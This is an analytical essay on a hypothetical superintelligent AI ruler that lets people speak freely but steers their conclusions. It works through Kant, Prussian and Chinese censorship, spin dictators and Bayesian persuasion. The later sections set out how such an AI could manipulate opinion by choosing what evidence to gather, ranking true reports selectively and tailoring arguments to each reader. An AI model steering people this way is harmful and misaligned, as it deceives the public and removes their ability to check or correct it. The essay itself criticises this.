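# Free public discussion under a superintelligent ruler that can steer opinion

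## What did Kant mean by "argue, but obey", and why ask it of an AI ruler?

In political philosophy and the theory of AI governance, the problem of free public discussion under a superintelligent ruler is whether unlimited discussion would still be worth anything to the people who take part in it. The hypothetical ruler is an AI system that outthinks human beings in every field and has standing authority to govern a society. It wishes its people well and punishes nobody for speaking. But it also runs the channels through which they read, search and talk, so it chooses what they see, how it is worded and which arguments they meet.

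Suppose the AI ruler decides to ration water in a dry province by household rather than by person. A schoolteacher with five children publishes a long essay against the decision, with three arguments and a table of local well levels. The ruler doesn't remove the essay or send police to the teacher. Its systems send the full essay to a few thousand people who already agree with it. Most other readers get an accurate two-sentence summary that mentions only the weakest argument, alongside a courteous reply with better data. A month later, most of the province supports rationing by household, and the teacher is still free to write.

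Everyone in this province has formal freedom of speech, meaning that nobody forbids or punishes anything anyone says. It is harder to settle whether they have had a free discussion. In *An Answer to the Question* (1784), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant defended an arrangement much like theirs, but with an absolute monarch instead of an AI. Subjects may argue without limit, and in exchange they obey.

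### Public and private reason

Kant's essay is usually called "What is Enlightenment?", after the question in its title. The theologian Johann Friedrich Zöllner had asked that question in a Berlin monthly in December 1783, complaining that he had found no answer anywhere. The historian James Schmidt traces the dispute behind it in *Kant and the Politics of Enlightenment* (2012). A secret society of Berlin intellectuals was arguing over how far the state could loosen its control of the press before open criticism undid the customs and beliefs on which society rested.

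Kant defines enlightenment as a person's way out of an immaturity that is their own fault. Immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and it is a person's own fault when they lack courage rather than intellect. People find it comfortable to rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience, and a physician for their diet. The guides, whom Kant calls guardians, have every reason to prolong this immaturity. They keep people in baby walkers, like infants, and then point out how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Few individuals escape by their own efforts, but Kant thinks the enlightenment of a whole public is "almost inevitable" if it has freedom, because a few people will always think for themselves and spread the habit.

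Kant asks for the freedom to make public use of one's reason, but he doesn't use "public" and "private" in their modern senses. A person makes *public* use of reason when writing in his own name for the entire reading public, and *private* use when speaking in a post or office, however large the audience. In *Kant's political enlightenment* (2023), the philosopher Roberta Pasquarè explains this paradox by considering in whose name a person speaks. An official delivers what someone else has prescribed, while an author answers for himself.

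Kant gives three examples. An officer must not debate an order while on duty, but he may later publish criticism of errors in the military service. A taxpayer must pay, and the state may punish him for complaining insolently when payment is due, since this could spread disobedience. He may still argue in print that the tax is unjust. A clergyman must teach his congregation the doctrine of the church that appointed him, but as a scholar he may tell the public where he thinks it is mistaken. If he found anything in the doctrine that contradicted religion itself, he would have to resign.

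Kant therefore arrives at the formula "Argue as much as you want and about what you want, but obey!", which he attributes to the only ruler in the world who says such a thing. The editor of Kant's *An Answer to the Question* in the Cambridge edition identifies that ruler as Frederick the Great of Prussia. In practice, Frederick's subjects had rather less freedom than this on political matters.

Kant adds that no republic would dare to say "argue, but obey". Only a ruler who is himself enlightened and has a large, disciplined army can say it. Kant calls this a paradox and does little to explain it. The political theorist Robert Taylor (2012) reconstructs the reasoning in *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Essay "What Is Enlightenment?"*. Free criticism weakens the authority of priests, doctors and officers of the law. A republic responds to its citizens, who are still only half enlightened,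 so it would censor the ideas that frightened or offended them and would handle any disorder badly. A monarch with an army can let people argue. Kant compares the inclination to think freely to a seed and civil order to the hard shell around it, which gives the seed room to grow. On Taylor's reading, the seed eventually breaks the shell, and a people that has learned to think for itself comes to govern itself.

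An AI ruler would meet Kant's condition better than Frederick did. If it controlled the police, the electricity supply and the payment system, published criticism would not threaten its rule. By Kant's reasoning, it could permit more argument than any government in history at almost no risk.

### The freedom of the pen

Kant returned to the subject nine years later in *Theory and Practice* (1793), under a new king and stricter censorship. The second of its three parts is about politics. Kant insisted that his editor print all three in a single issue. Schmidt thinks he probably did this so that the censor would not review the political part by itself.

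In that part, Kant argues against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a ruler has no contractual obligations to the people and can do them no injustice. Kant concedes that subjects may never rebel, even against a ruler who has broken the original contract and governs as a tyrant. If the people and the ruler disagree about whether he has broken it, neither side can judge its own cause. A judge placed above both would be the real head of state, and the people could then have the same dispute with that judge. But Kant holds that the people still have rights that they cannot give up even if they wish to. Since they may not defend these rights by force, they can defend them only by publishing, and Kant calls freedom of the pen "the only safeguard of the rights of the people".

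Kant defends public criticism because a ban would keep from the ruler facts that he would act on if he knew them. A subject who may not resist has to assume that the ruler means him no wrong. He must therefore attribute any injustice he suffers to the ruler's mistake or failure to foresee what a law would do. A ruler of good will would want to hear of it, so citizens must be free, with his approval, to say in public what seems unjust in his measures. Anyone who denies this has to suppose that the ruler never errs and knows everything, which would make him "more than a human being".

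For Kant, a ruler's good will is not enough. He calls a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children "the greatest conceivable despotism", because the subjects can only wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy. In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), he predicts that even people who had lived like "docile sheep", well fed and safe under a kind master, would rise up if the master openly announced that they had no rights against him.

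The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1984), in *What is Enlightenment?*, describes Kant's offer to Frederick as a "contract of rational despotism with free reason". The ruler gives up the power to suppress or punish what people address to the public, and in return gets immediate obedience. Kant adds further inducements, which Pasquarè sorts into four kinds: flattery (posterity will praise the ruler), protection of his dignity (a ruler who meddles in learned disputes invites the retort that Caesar is not above the grammarians), reassurance that free discussion will not cause unrest, and the practical benefit of exposing officials who keep people dependent on them. The people give up resistance and obey even the laws they think unjust. In return, they get the chance to learn to think and, slowly, an influence on government as better arguments reach the ruler.

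Foucault says the contract holds only if the political principle people are asked to obey conforms to universal reason. Kant tests a law by asking whether a people could impose it on itself. A law that fixed a religious creed for all time would fail, because it would stop later generations from correcting their ancestors' mistakes.

The people obey immediately but benefit only later, through the effects of public discussion. Kant had some grounds for expecting that benefit, which Taylor draws from Kant's other writings: states compete with one another, a ruler who stifles thought falls behind, and kings who run short of money end up ceding power to assemblies, as Louis XVI did when he called the Estates General. A superintelligent ruler probably would not depend on its subjects' talents or taxes in the same way. If it did not, the benefit to the people would have to come from the force of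 the discussion itself.

### What Kant did not need to defend

The bargain assumes that the ruler who permits the debate does not also produce its conclusions. Kant never argues for this assumption, and he had little reason to, since Frederick could ban a book or give a writer a pension but could not choose what each person in Prussia read next or rewrite a pamphlet's argument on its way to the reader.

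Kant knew about manipulation, which the guardians in his essay practise, but he expected it to fail in the end. He thought that some guardians would think for themselves and dissent, and that prejudices would eventually harm the people who planted them. He also says that rulers have no interest in playing guardian over the arts and sciences. He comes closest to stating the premise near the end of the 1784 essay, where he says people will gradually work their own way out of barbarism as long as nobody deliberately adopts "artificial measures" to keep them in it. Much depends on that condition. A single AI system has no colleagues who might dissent, unless someone builds them in, and a ruler that cares about its people's welfare has an interest in what they believe about medicine or economics as much as about religion. Whether planted beliefs would eventually harm an AI ruler is an empirical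 question.

Without that premise, some of Kant's arguments weaken more than others. The argument from information partly survives. The ruler can still read the schoolteacher's essay and learn about the wells, whatever its systems then do with the essay, though it might already know the well levels. It would learn less from public opinion as a whole, because it would have partly shaped the opinion it was measuring. Kant could dismiss a claim as absurd if it implied that the ruler was "more than a human being". That phrase is closer to an accurate description of a superintelligence, though outthinking everyone is still far from being infallible.

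The argument from safeguard fares much worse. Public writing protects people because others read it, object in turn, and confront the ruler with a public that has judged it. If the ruler settles what the public concludes, it judges its own cause. Kant used the rule that no one may do so to deny people a right to rebel, so his subjects have no other defence. Foucault identifies a related gap. He says that leaving individuals unhindered is enough to secure their freedom to reason, but that it remains unclear what would secure the *public* use of reason. Leaving the schoolteacher alone lets him write his essay but does not protect his readers from having their opinions steered.

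A defender of the AI ruler can reply that, according to Kant, a law is just if a people *could* agree to it, even if they would probably refuse in their present frame of mind. Pasquarè adds that an opinion does not count as the people's will merely because it is widespread. So if the water plan passes Kant's test, its justice does not depend on what the province's debate concluded or who arranged it. This is a strong reply about the justice of particular laws, but it conflicts with two other parts of Kant's thought. He holds that each individual needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion he lives under is lawful, and a conviction that someone else engineered is at best a doubtful case of that. On Pasquarè's reading, arguments meant to intimidate or seduce also have no place in public reasoning, because they violate the ideas of freedom and dignity. However, Kant left it to the participants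 to avoid such arguments. He asked the ruler only not to interfere, a demand he could make of a king who did not control the post, the bookshops and what every reader saw.

All discussion involves influence, and Kant thought that people reason well only in company, so it doesn't follow that citizens should want a discussion free of influence. Taylor distinguishes the guidance of fellow participants from that of guardians by its effect on people's thinking. Guardians want people to think as little as possible, and to use set formulas when they do. A fellow participant questions their assumptions and makes them defend their claims. The AI ruler's reply to the schoolteacher could be either kind of guidance.

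### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Kant's bargain would apply only to some powerful AIs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes several types of system, which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, pursuing aims that may be very long-range. Genies and sovereigns differ little, and any of the types could more or less imitate the others. The guide suggests that much of the difference lies in how far humans keep a continuing say in what the system does. By this definition, even an autonomous AI office clerk is a sovereign. The AI ruler discussed here is a sovereign that also has standing authority to govern.

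Only a ruler can demand obedience, since anyone who dislikes an oracle's answer can ignore it. The distinction matters less for shaping opinion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is still an agent, one whose actions consist of text. If a million people ask it whether the water plan is fair, its answers will affect what people in the province think, even though it has commanded nothing. The AI ruler both enforces the plan and supplies much of the text from which people form their view of it.

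### The hollowing claim

To say what is wrong with the schoolteacher's situation, we first need to define several terms. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or wants by giving them arguments, information or appeals. *Curation* is selecting, ordering and recommending what people see. *Framing* is presenting facts in a wording or context that favours one reading. All three happen in any healthy society. Lawyers persuade, librarians curate, and anyone who writes a summary has to frame it somehow.

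*Steering* is choosing what people see or are told because of the conclusion it will lead them to. It can work through persuasion, curation or framing, and it requires no false statement. The ruler's systems put the weakest of the teacher's arguments in the summary. Although readers see the same summary either way, this is steering if the systems chose that argument to bring readers round to rationing by household, and bad curation if they chose it because it was the quickest to explain.

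A *hollow discussion* is formally free, but its outcome depends on someone's steering rather than on the participants' reasons. The hollowing claim is that public discussion would be hollow under an AI ruler that steered it, even if everyone spoke freely.

One can test the claim by treating the public's conclusion as dependent on the outcome the ruler aims for and the reasons that citizens have and put forward. The test changes one of these at a time. The first question is whether opinion would have swung to rationing by head if the ruler had preferred it and the wells, the essays and the people of the province had been the same. The second is whether opinion would have moved if the ruler's aim had been the same but the teacher had found a decisive error in the official data. The discussion is hollow to the extent that the public's conclusion changes with the ruler's aim but not with the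 citizens' reasons.

The test needs to vary the ruler's aim and the reasons separately. A benevolent and competent ruler will usually aim at the conclusion that the best reasons support, so the result looks the same as if the citizens had argued their way there unaided. Separating the two shows what would happen if the ruler were mistaken, which is the situation for which Kant wanted freedom of the pen.

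Hollowness also comes in degrees. Suppose that without steering the province would split 55 to 45 against rationing by household. If steering can bring three people in every hundred over to the ruler's side, the opponents still win, 52 to 48, and the citizens' reasons have decided the matter. If it can bring over ten, the ruler wins 55 to 45. The ruler would also win any other question on which its side started less than ten percentage points short of a majority, but would still lose the more lopsided ones. So the claim might hold for a society's close disputes but not for its settled convictions. Experiments can partly answer how large such shifts can be, how long they last and whether citizens can undo them by arguing back. Experiments on present-day AI systems can show how opinion moves, but they can't establish an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

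## How have past rulers managed opinion while letting people talk?

Not all of Frederick the Great's subjects thought they were free. In August 1769, fifteen years before Kant's essay, the dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote to his friend Friedrich Nicolai, a Berlin publisher, telling him not to boast about Berlin's freedom of thought and writing. In a passage quoted by the historian Hans Erich Bödeker, Lessing says that this freedom amounts to bringing to market "many a stupidity directed against religion", and that an honest man must soon be ashamed to use it. Lessing added that if someone in Berlin told the truth to the courtiers, as Joseph von Sonnenfels had done in Vienna, or spoke up for the rights of subjects against exploitation and despotism, as people were doing even in France and Denmark, Nicolai would soon learn which country in Europe was the most slavish.

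According to Lessing, Frederick tolerated argument where it could not hurt him. The king was not a believer, so jokes about priests did him no harm, but criticism of his taxes or his army might have.

### Berlin's reluctant censors

Nicolai could have replied that the censors hardly troubled anyone. An edict of 1749 did require printers to get a censor's approval before printing a book, on pain of a fine of 100 thalers, and outlawed writings against religion, the state and good morals. But the historian Edoardo Tortarolo (1991), in *Zensur, öffentliche Meinung und Politik in der Berliner Spätaufklärung*, shows how poorly this worked. Censors earned very little and came under pressure from both publishers and ministers. When the censor for history died, the mathematician Leonhard Euler had to tell the king that no member of the Academy of Sciences wanted the job. The official who finally took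 it in 1759 agreed after learning that nobody had submitted a single sheet for a year. Ten years later, a journalist who wanted his periodical censored so that he could legally print it complained to the king that none of the censors he knew had time to read it.

In 1775, Nicolai told the authorities that he had never dealt with the censors in thirteen years as a publisher, and had never heard of the 1749 edict. He did not find this surprising, since one of the royal censors wrote for his journal. Courts occasionally convicted booksellers, but Frederick pardoned nearly all of them.

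Newspapers had less freedom. In 1750 Frederick ordered their censor to let nothing offensive stand, especially on public affairs, but five years later he found that the order was far from fully followed. Governments elsewhere in Europe used a gentler method to keep the press off domestic politics. According to a history of censorship republished by Brewminate, they let newspapers report events abroad because foreign news distracted readers from affairs at home.

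In early 1767, when Berliners were saying that a war was about to begin, Frederick made up the distraction himself rather than forbid the talk or argue against it. On 5 March the *Vossische Zeitung*, a Berlin newspaper, reported that a storm over Potsdam had dropped hailstones the size of pumpkins, which killed an ox at the plough and broke a brewer's arm. There had been no such storm, but Johann Daniel Titius, a professor of natural philosophy at Wittenberg, published a treatise on it the following year. The Victorian historian Thomas Carlyle reprints the article in his *History of Friedrich II of Prussia*, traces it to the king's own collected works, and gives the war rumours as the king's motive.

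His ministers could also obstruct a publication without banning it. When *Horus*, a novel that presented astrology in the language of the Enlightenment, became a sensation in 1783, the government did not dare prohibit it but made it harder to sell. That same summer a doctor named Uhden began a fortnightly newspaper for Freemasons with a print run of 500. The government and the leading lodges favoured rationalism, and respected Freemasons complained about the paper's mystical themes to the minister Ewald von Hertzberg, who had it shut down. Uhden protested that he had printed nothing against the state or good morals. Tortarolo thinks this was true but made no difference, because press freedom in Prussia depended on trust and on an unwritten agreement between the government and the writers it approved of.

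Berlin's political and intellectual elite, including many of the people who ran this system, largely regarded censorship as part of press freedom rather than a restriction on it, because they thought censors kept superstition from drowning out reason. In 1781, when Frederick wanted public discussion of his new legal code, his minister Carmer welcomed printed proposals from capable people but worried about pamphlets that would only confuse the public and fill it with prejudices. A benevolent AI ruler might reason similarly about the schoolteacher's essay on the wells.

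### Whose fault is immaturity?

Kant's friend Johann Georg Hamann saw this gap in the 1784 essay within days of reading it. He wrote about it on 18 December to Christian Jacob Kraus, Kant's colleague at Königsberg, in a letter translated by Green (1999) in *Hamann's letter to Kraus*. Kant had blamed the immature for their own immaturity, but Hamann asked about the guardian, without whom nobody could be a ward. He asked how a philosopher could accuse people of cowardice when their guardian had a large, disciplined army to vouch for his infallibility. He also rejected Kant's division between public and private reason, asking what good freedom was as a holiday costume if he had to wear a slave's smock at home.

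Hamann reversed Kant's definition of enlightenment by blaming the guardians for people's dependence. In the version quoted in First Things' *Hamann, Kant, Enlightenment*, true enlightenment is the dependent person's departure from "an exceedingly self-incurred guardianship". The guardians are at fault because they appointed themselves, and Hamann counted Kant among them. Freyenhagen (2026) develops this charge in *Enlightening*, arguing that to write his essay on enlightenment at all, Kant had to count himself among the few who already thought for themselves and could lead the "great masses" out of their immaturity. Freyenhagen grants that Kant never told his readers what to think, but objects to the position from which he addressed them.

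This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kant, since any teacher knows something the pupil does not, and Kant's readers could close the journal. It applies more strongly to a ruler who controls what people read. If most of the province sees only a two-sentence summary of the schoolteacher's essay, it would be odd to call readers lazy for not considering his other two arguments.

### The reprimand of 1794

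Frederick died in 1786. His nephew and successor, Frederick William II, was devout and put Johann Christoph Woellner, a former pastor, in charge of religious affairs. In July 1788 they issued an Edict on Religion, which, according to *The Enlightenment on Trial*, forbade sermons that undermined popular belief in the Trinity and the Bible. An edict on censorship followed in December. According to Tortarolo, the second edict barely changed the law, but the new king appointed censors who took the work of applying it seriously.

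In 1792 the Berlin censors refused the second in a series of articles Kant had written on religion. He got round them by having a complete book, *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, approved by the philosophy faculty at Jena, in another German state. On 1 October 1794 Woellner wrote to him in the king's name, accusing him of misusing his philosophy to distort and disparage basic teachings of Christianity and threatening unpleasant measures if he continued. Kant replied with a promise, as "Your Majesty's most loyal subject", to say nothing more about religion in lectures or in print. After the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself released and published both letters in the preface to *The Contest of Faculties*. He explained there that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would bind him only during that king's lifetime.

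Kant had addressed the reading public in his own name, which was the use of reason the bargain was supposed to protect, and he had obeyed throughout. But he could not enforce the bargain, and it lapsed when a new king inherited the throne. In both reigns, the ruler and his officials decided the limits of argument. Uhden had already lost his newspaper under Frederick. *The Enlightenment on Trial* also uses two court cases to argue that Prussian officials who opposed the Edict on Religion still used state power to enforce their own idea of enlightened discipline.

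### Fear, friction and flooding

Modern governments have far better tools for managing opinion than earlier rulers had, and researchers have studied China's use of them most carefully. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts sorts these tools into three kinds. *Fear* deters people from speaking or reading by threatening to punish them, so it works only if they know about the threat. *Friction* makes information take more time, money or effort to reach, much as a tax raises the price of goods. A page may load slowly, a search engine may put a story far down its results, or a reader may need special software to open a foreign site. *Flooding* leaves unwelcome information in place but surrounds it with so much other material that people are less likely to come across it.

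Roberts argues that the Chinese authorities direct fear mainly at journalists, activists and other prominent people, and rely on friction and flooding for everyone else. Most people have little time for politics and will not go to much trouble for a story they do not know they are missing. Determined people can still get through, but the authorities can tolerate that if there are few of them. Open repression is also risky, because people learn from it that there is something to find. William Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that when China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users who wanted their photographs back installed software to get past the block. They then also joined Twitter and Facebook and read Wikipedia pages that the state had long blocked.

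China also bans speech on a huge scale. It blocks foreign news sites, requires companies to delete posts, and imprisons critics. Roberts counts deletion and blocking as friction because readers usually don't notice them, but to its writer, a deleted post is also a ban. Only some of the methods she describes, such as slow pages, reordered search results and flooding, are compatible with formal freedom of speech.

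For much of the 2010s, Chinese censors had a narrower target than outsiders assumed. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted different kinds of posts at random, and watched which ones appeared. Censors were much more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action, whether the posts supported or opposed the government. They were no more likely to remove criticism of the government and its leaders than praise. As in Frederick's Berlin, the censors mainly restricted talk that might lead to disobedience.

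### 448 million posts

Flooding is harder to study than deletion because the people posting pretend to be ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users had long suspected that the government paid people to defend it online, and called them the "fifty-cent party" after the rumoured fee per post. Most observers assumed these people argued with critics.

King, Pan and Roberts tested that assumption in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). They used a leaked archive of emails from 2013 and 2014, sent to and from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. Local officials had reported their completed posts to the office, and the researchers recovered 43,757 of them. Nearly all came from government employees, who apparently wrote them as part of their jobs and not for fifty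 cents apiece. About four-fifths of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for the country, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and hopes for a better future, and almost none argued with anyone. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might have led to protests, such as riots in Xinjiang in the summer of 2013.

The researchers scaled up Zhanggong's output, assuming the rest of the country behaved similarly, and estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. Roughly half were on government websites, and the rest made up about one in every 178 posts on commercial social media. The estimate depends on how typical Zhanggong was. As a partial check, the researchers identified people elsewhere in China who had probably written such posts and asked them, under a pretext, whether they had been guiding public opinion. More than half of those who answered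 said yes, close to the rate among people the leak had already exposed as writing the posts. This result gives some support to the estimate of how much the government wrote, but the estimate does not measure how many minds the posts changed or how many protests they averted.

Frederick and, two and a half centuries later, the officials of Zhanggong changed the subject instead of arguing. King and his colleagues think this is sensible, because a reply keeps a grievance in view and may provoke further replies. Flooding also differs from what the AI ruler does to the schoolteacher, because it distracts people from having a discussion, while the ruler lets them have one and steers them to the conclusion it has chosen.

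### Open access in Beijing

If friction and flooding work because people do not go looking, then removing the barriers should change little. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They recruited nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free software for reaching the uncensored internet for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit blocked foreign news sites by sending them newsletters about foreign coverage and quizzes with small cash prizes, whose answers they could find on those sites. Chen and Yang tracked what the students read and surveyed their knowledge and opinions.

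Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. The encouraged students began reading foreign news and kept reading it after the quizzes stopped. They learned about events that domestic media had left out and trusted the government less. They became more pessimistic about China's economy, and more of them planned to leave the country. Some paid to keep the software when the free period ended. So the students had not been indifferent to this information, but apparently they did not know how much they would value it until they had read some.

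The experiment also suggests that the block was not the only thing keeping students from foreign news, since lifting it was not enough. The block still mattered, because the information behind it changed the minds of those who read it. The students had also grown up with censorship, which may have taught them to expect little from news, so a population that had never lived under a ban might be more curious. Roommates of the informed students learned a little from them, but so little that, in Chen and Yang's model, the censorship system could survive even if many people gained open access.

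The encouragement may be the part of this most relevant to the AI ruler. A few months of newsletters and quizzes changed what students chose to read for at least a year afterwards, and their political views changed with it. The encouragement was used to widen the students' reading, but a ruler could use the same method to narrow it.

### Rule by spin

China is unusual in how much effort it puts into blocking. Other autocrats have stayed in office for years while letting opposition newspapers publish and opposition parties run. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call them *spin dictators*, in a 2022 book of that name. A spin dictator persuades people that he is competent and hides whatever force he uses, whereas a fear dictator terrorises people into obeying. Their examples of spin dictators include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Viktor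 Orbán in Hungary and Vladimir Putin in his early years in power. Guriev and Treisman classified dictators partly by how many political killings and prisoners they had and whether they tolerated some opposition. The share who ruled by fear fell from about 60% of those who came to power in the 1970s to fewer than 10% of those who did in the 2000s, while the share who ruled by spin rose from 13% to more than half.

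Their explanation divides society into an informed elite, who know how competent the ruler is, and a wider public, who judge him by their living standards and by what they hear. An incompetent ruler stays in power if he can keep the elite from telling the public. He may bribe them, buy their newspapers or sue them for libel. Mass arrests would defeat the purpose, because a competent ruler wouldn't need them and the public would conclude that he is incompetent.

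The method is well documented in Peru, because Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, recorded his bribes and had many of them filmed. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he paid television owners about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians, which suggests he thought the television owners could hurt him most. But he did not bribe Canal N, a cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a tape of him bribing a congressman, other channels soon repeated it, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

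Spin dictators usually mislead people in order to appear competent. A benevolent superintelligence would actually be competent, so it would not have that reason, but it would still have something to hide, which is how much of the public's agreement it had produced.

### What held these rulers back

All of these rulers depended on many people to do the work. Frederick could not find enough censors, and those he did find often sympathised with the writers. Zhanggong's officials had to write their posts and then report them by email, and Montesinos had to bribe each television station owner in person. Staff cost money, had their own opinions and left evidence. Much of what we know about fabricated posts in China and bribery in Peru comes from leaks that might not have happened with a smaller or more loyal staff. An AI ruler would face almost none of these limits. It could write a separate reply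 to every reader without employing anyone who might object or leak the files.

These rulers also knew very little about individual readers. Frederick's hailstorm story appeared in the same words for everyone who bought the newspaper, whether or not they were worried about war. Cheerleading posts reach contented and angry people alike, and friction stops only those who weren't very interested. Treating everyone alike made steering wasteful and easier to notice, because people who compared what they had seen would find that it was the same. A ruler that runs the search engine and answers people's questions could know which of the schoolteacher's three arguments would convince a particular reader.

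Intelligence alone, however, does not remove rival sources. In the Holy Roman Empire, many governments set their own censorship rules, and *Early French and German Defenses of Freedom of the Press* (Laursen and van der Zande, 2003) describes how this fragmentation helped writers escape. Johann Lorenz Schmidt, whose rationalist translation of part of the Bible was banned across the Empire, got out of jail and found refuge in Hamburg. Kant similarly relied on Jena, and Peruvians on Canal N. People under an AI ruler would have similar alternatives only if other states, other AI systems or independent publishers remained outside its control. Even then, they would need a reason to consult them, and the students in Beijing mostly did not look until someone prompted them. In the schoolteacher's province, the ruler's systems would decide who got such a prompt.

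## How could a ruler settle a debate without silencing anyone?

The dispute in the schoolteacher's province begins when some wells run low and ends a few months later with most people in favour of rationing water by household. In between, someone has to decide which facts to gather, which reports to rank first, how to summarise them, which argument each person hears, what wording to suggest when people reply, and how to show them what everyone else thinks. The AI ruler makes all of these choices, and it can use each one to move opinion without stopping the teacher from writing.

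### Which facts to gather

By choosing what to measure, the ruler can influence a debate before anyone has formed an opinion. If it measures how much water each plan would save, but not how much each child would get, a teacher whose best argument is about the children's share will have no figures to support it.

A ruler can steer citizens' opinions by choosing how to investigate a question, even if they know how it investigates and why. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows that he makes these decisions to win convictions, and she draws only the conclusions that the evidence warrants. He still wins twice as many convictions as he would if his investigation always revealed the truth.

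The same numbers work for a ruler and a public. Suppose people think any new measure has a 30% chance of being good, and support one only if they think the chance is at least 50%. Without more information, they would reject every measure. The ruler wants every measure to pass, so it tries each one in a pilot scheme and publishes the result, whatever it is. As everyone knows, it chooses the pilot villages so that a good measure always succeeds there, while a bad one succeeds 3 times in 7.

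Out of 100 measures, 30 are good, and all of these pass the pilot. So do 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the 60 measures that pass are good, so people who hear that a measure passed correctly put the chance that it is good at 50%, and they support it. The other 40 measures fail, and people know for certain that these are bad. The ruler therefore wins support 60% of the time, compared with 30% if only good measures could pass.

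The ruler can't push this any further, because if bad measures succeeded more than 3 times in 7, most successes would be bad measures, and people would stop supporting measures that succeed. In this kind of case, the highest rate of support a ruler can reach is the public's starting belief divided by the confidence it demands, which here is 30 divided by 50, or 60%. If people had started out thinking only 5% of measures were good, the ruler could have won their support at most 10% of the time.

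The ruler also can't change what people believe on average, even though the pilots change what they decide. After 60 of the pilots people put the chance at 50%, and after the other 40 they put it at zero, which averages out at 30%, where they started. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the average stays the same for any investigation a sender could design, provided that the audience reasons correctly. So if some results make people more confident, others must make them less so.

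The public still loses something. It accepts 30 good measures and 30 bad ones, and rejects 40 bad ones, so it decides correctly 70 times in 100. It would have done equally well by rejecting all 100 without reading or discussing the published results. An accurate pilot would have let it decide correctly every time.

A ruler that shared the public's idea of a good measure would have no reason to do this, and would run the most accurate pilot it could. It would be tempted only if it thought it knew better. For example, it might care more than the voters do about people who will need the water in fifty years, and so want a measure to pass even if fully informed voters would reject it. The ruler would also have to stick to the design it announced and publish the failures. That is hard for human politicians, but it might be easier for an AI ruler that opened its methods to inspection.

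A single judge can never do worse with evidence than without it, since she can ignore it. Voters don't have this protection, because each of them has to live with what the others decide. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a policy for an electorate with varied preferences. The politician can arrange for different results to win over different majorities. Under simple majority rule, this can leave most voters worse off than they would be without the politician's influence. Under some conditions, most of them would prefer a rule requiring more than a bare majority.

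### Which reports to rank first

The ruler can move people's average belief only if they misjudge how it chose the evidence they see. The simplest way to do this is to select which true reports reach them. Any ranking selects in this way, because readers stop after the first few items.

Suppose there are 20 true reports on the two water plans, ten favouring rationing by household and ten favouring rationing by person. Each report doubles the odds that its side is right. A reader who starts at even odds and reads all 20 ends at even odds, because the ten doublings in one direction cancel the ten in the other. Now suppose the ruler ranks the reports so that the reader sees only eight for household rationing and two against. The two against cancel two of the eight, and the remaining six doublings leave her at odds of 64 to 1 in favour of household rationing, or about 98% certain.

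She has read both sides, and everything she read was true. But if the ruler had preferred rationing by person, it could have used the same 20 reports to make her just as certain of the opposite. A discussion settled this way would be hollow because the ruler would have chosen the outcome.

The calculation assumes that she takes the ten reports as a fair sample. If she knew that the ruler would show her eight reports for and two against regardless of what the full set contained, she would learn almost nothing from the mixture and should stay close to even odds. Experiments can test whether people make this correction.

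In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with their guess. Suppose someone guesses high and sees 110, 130, 130 and 150. These average 130, but the two missing numbers must both be below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate for all six is 110. Enke told participants the rule and required them to answer questions about it correctly before they started.

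Many of them still answered as if the missing numbers did not exist. Among participants with a consistent way of answering, 87% made either the full correction or none. Those who made none had apparently not thought about the missing numbers, since a simple on-screen reminder cut the error by about half. The error also grew when the arithmetic was harder, so it may be worse in a debate about groundwater. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from other players' results.

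The tobacco industry relied on this kind of selection in the 1950s. Its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised the findings most favourable to smoking, including some by independent scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of the strategy. In the model, scientists test two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and share their results. By chance, some results favour the worse treatment. A propagandist collects those and passes them to policy makers, who also hear from some of the scientists directly.

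Over a wide range of settings, the scientists in the model converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood. Nobody fabricated anything. The policy makers updated correctly on each result they received, but they didn't allow for the propagandist's reasons for sending it. They did better when they heard from more of the scientists directly. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to report both sides fairly can unintentionally have the same effect as a propagandist. So a ruler could mislead people with a clumsy rule about balanced reporting, as well as by steering opinion.

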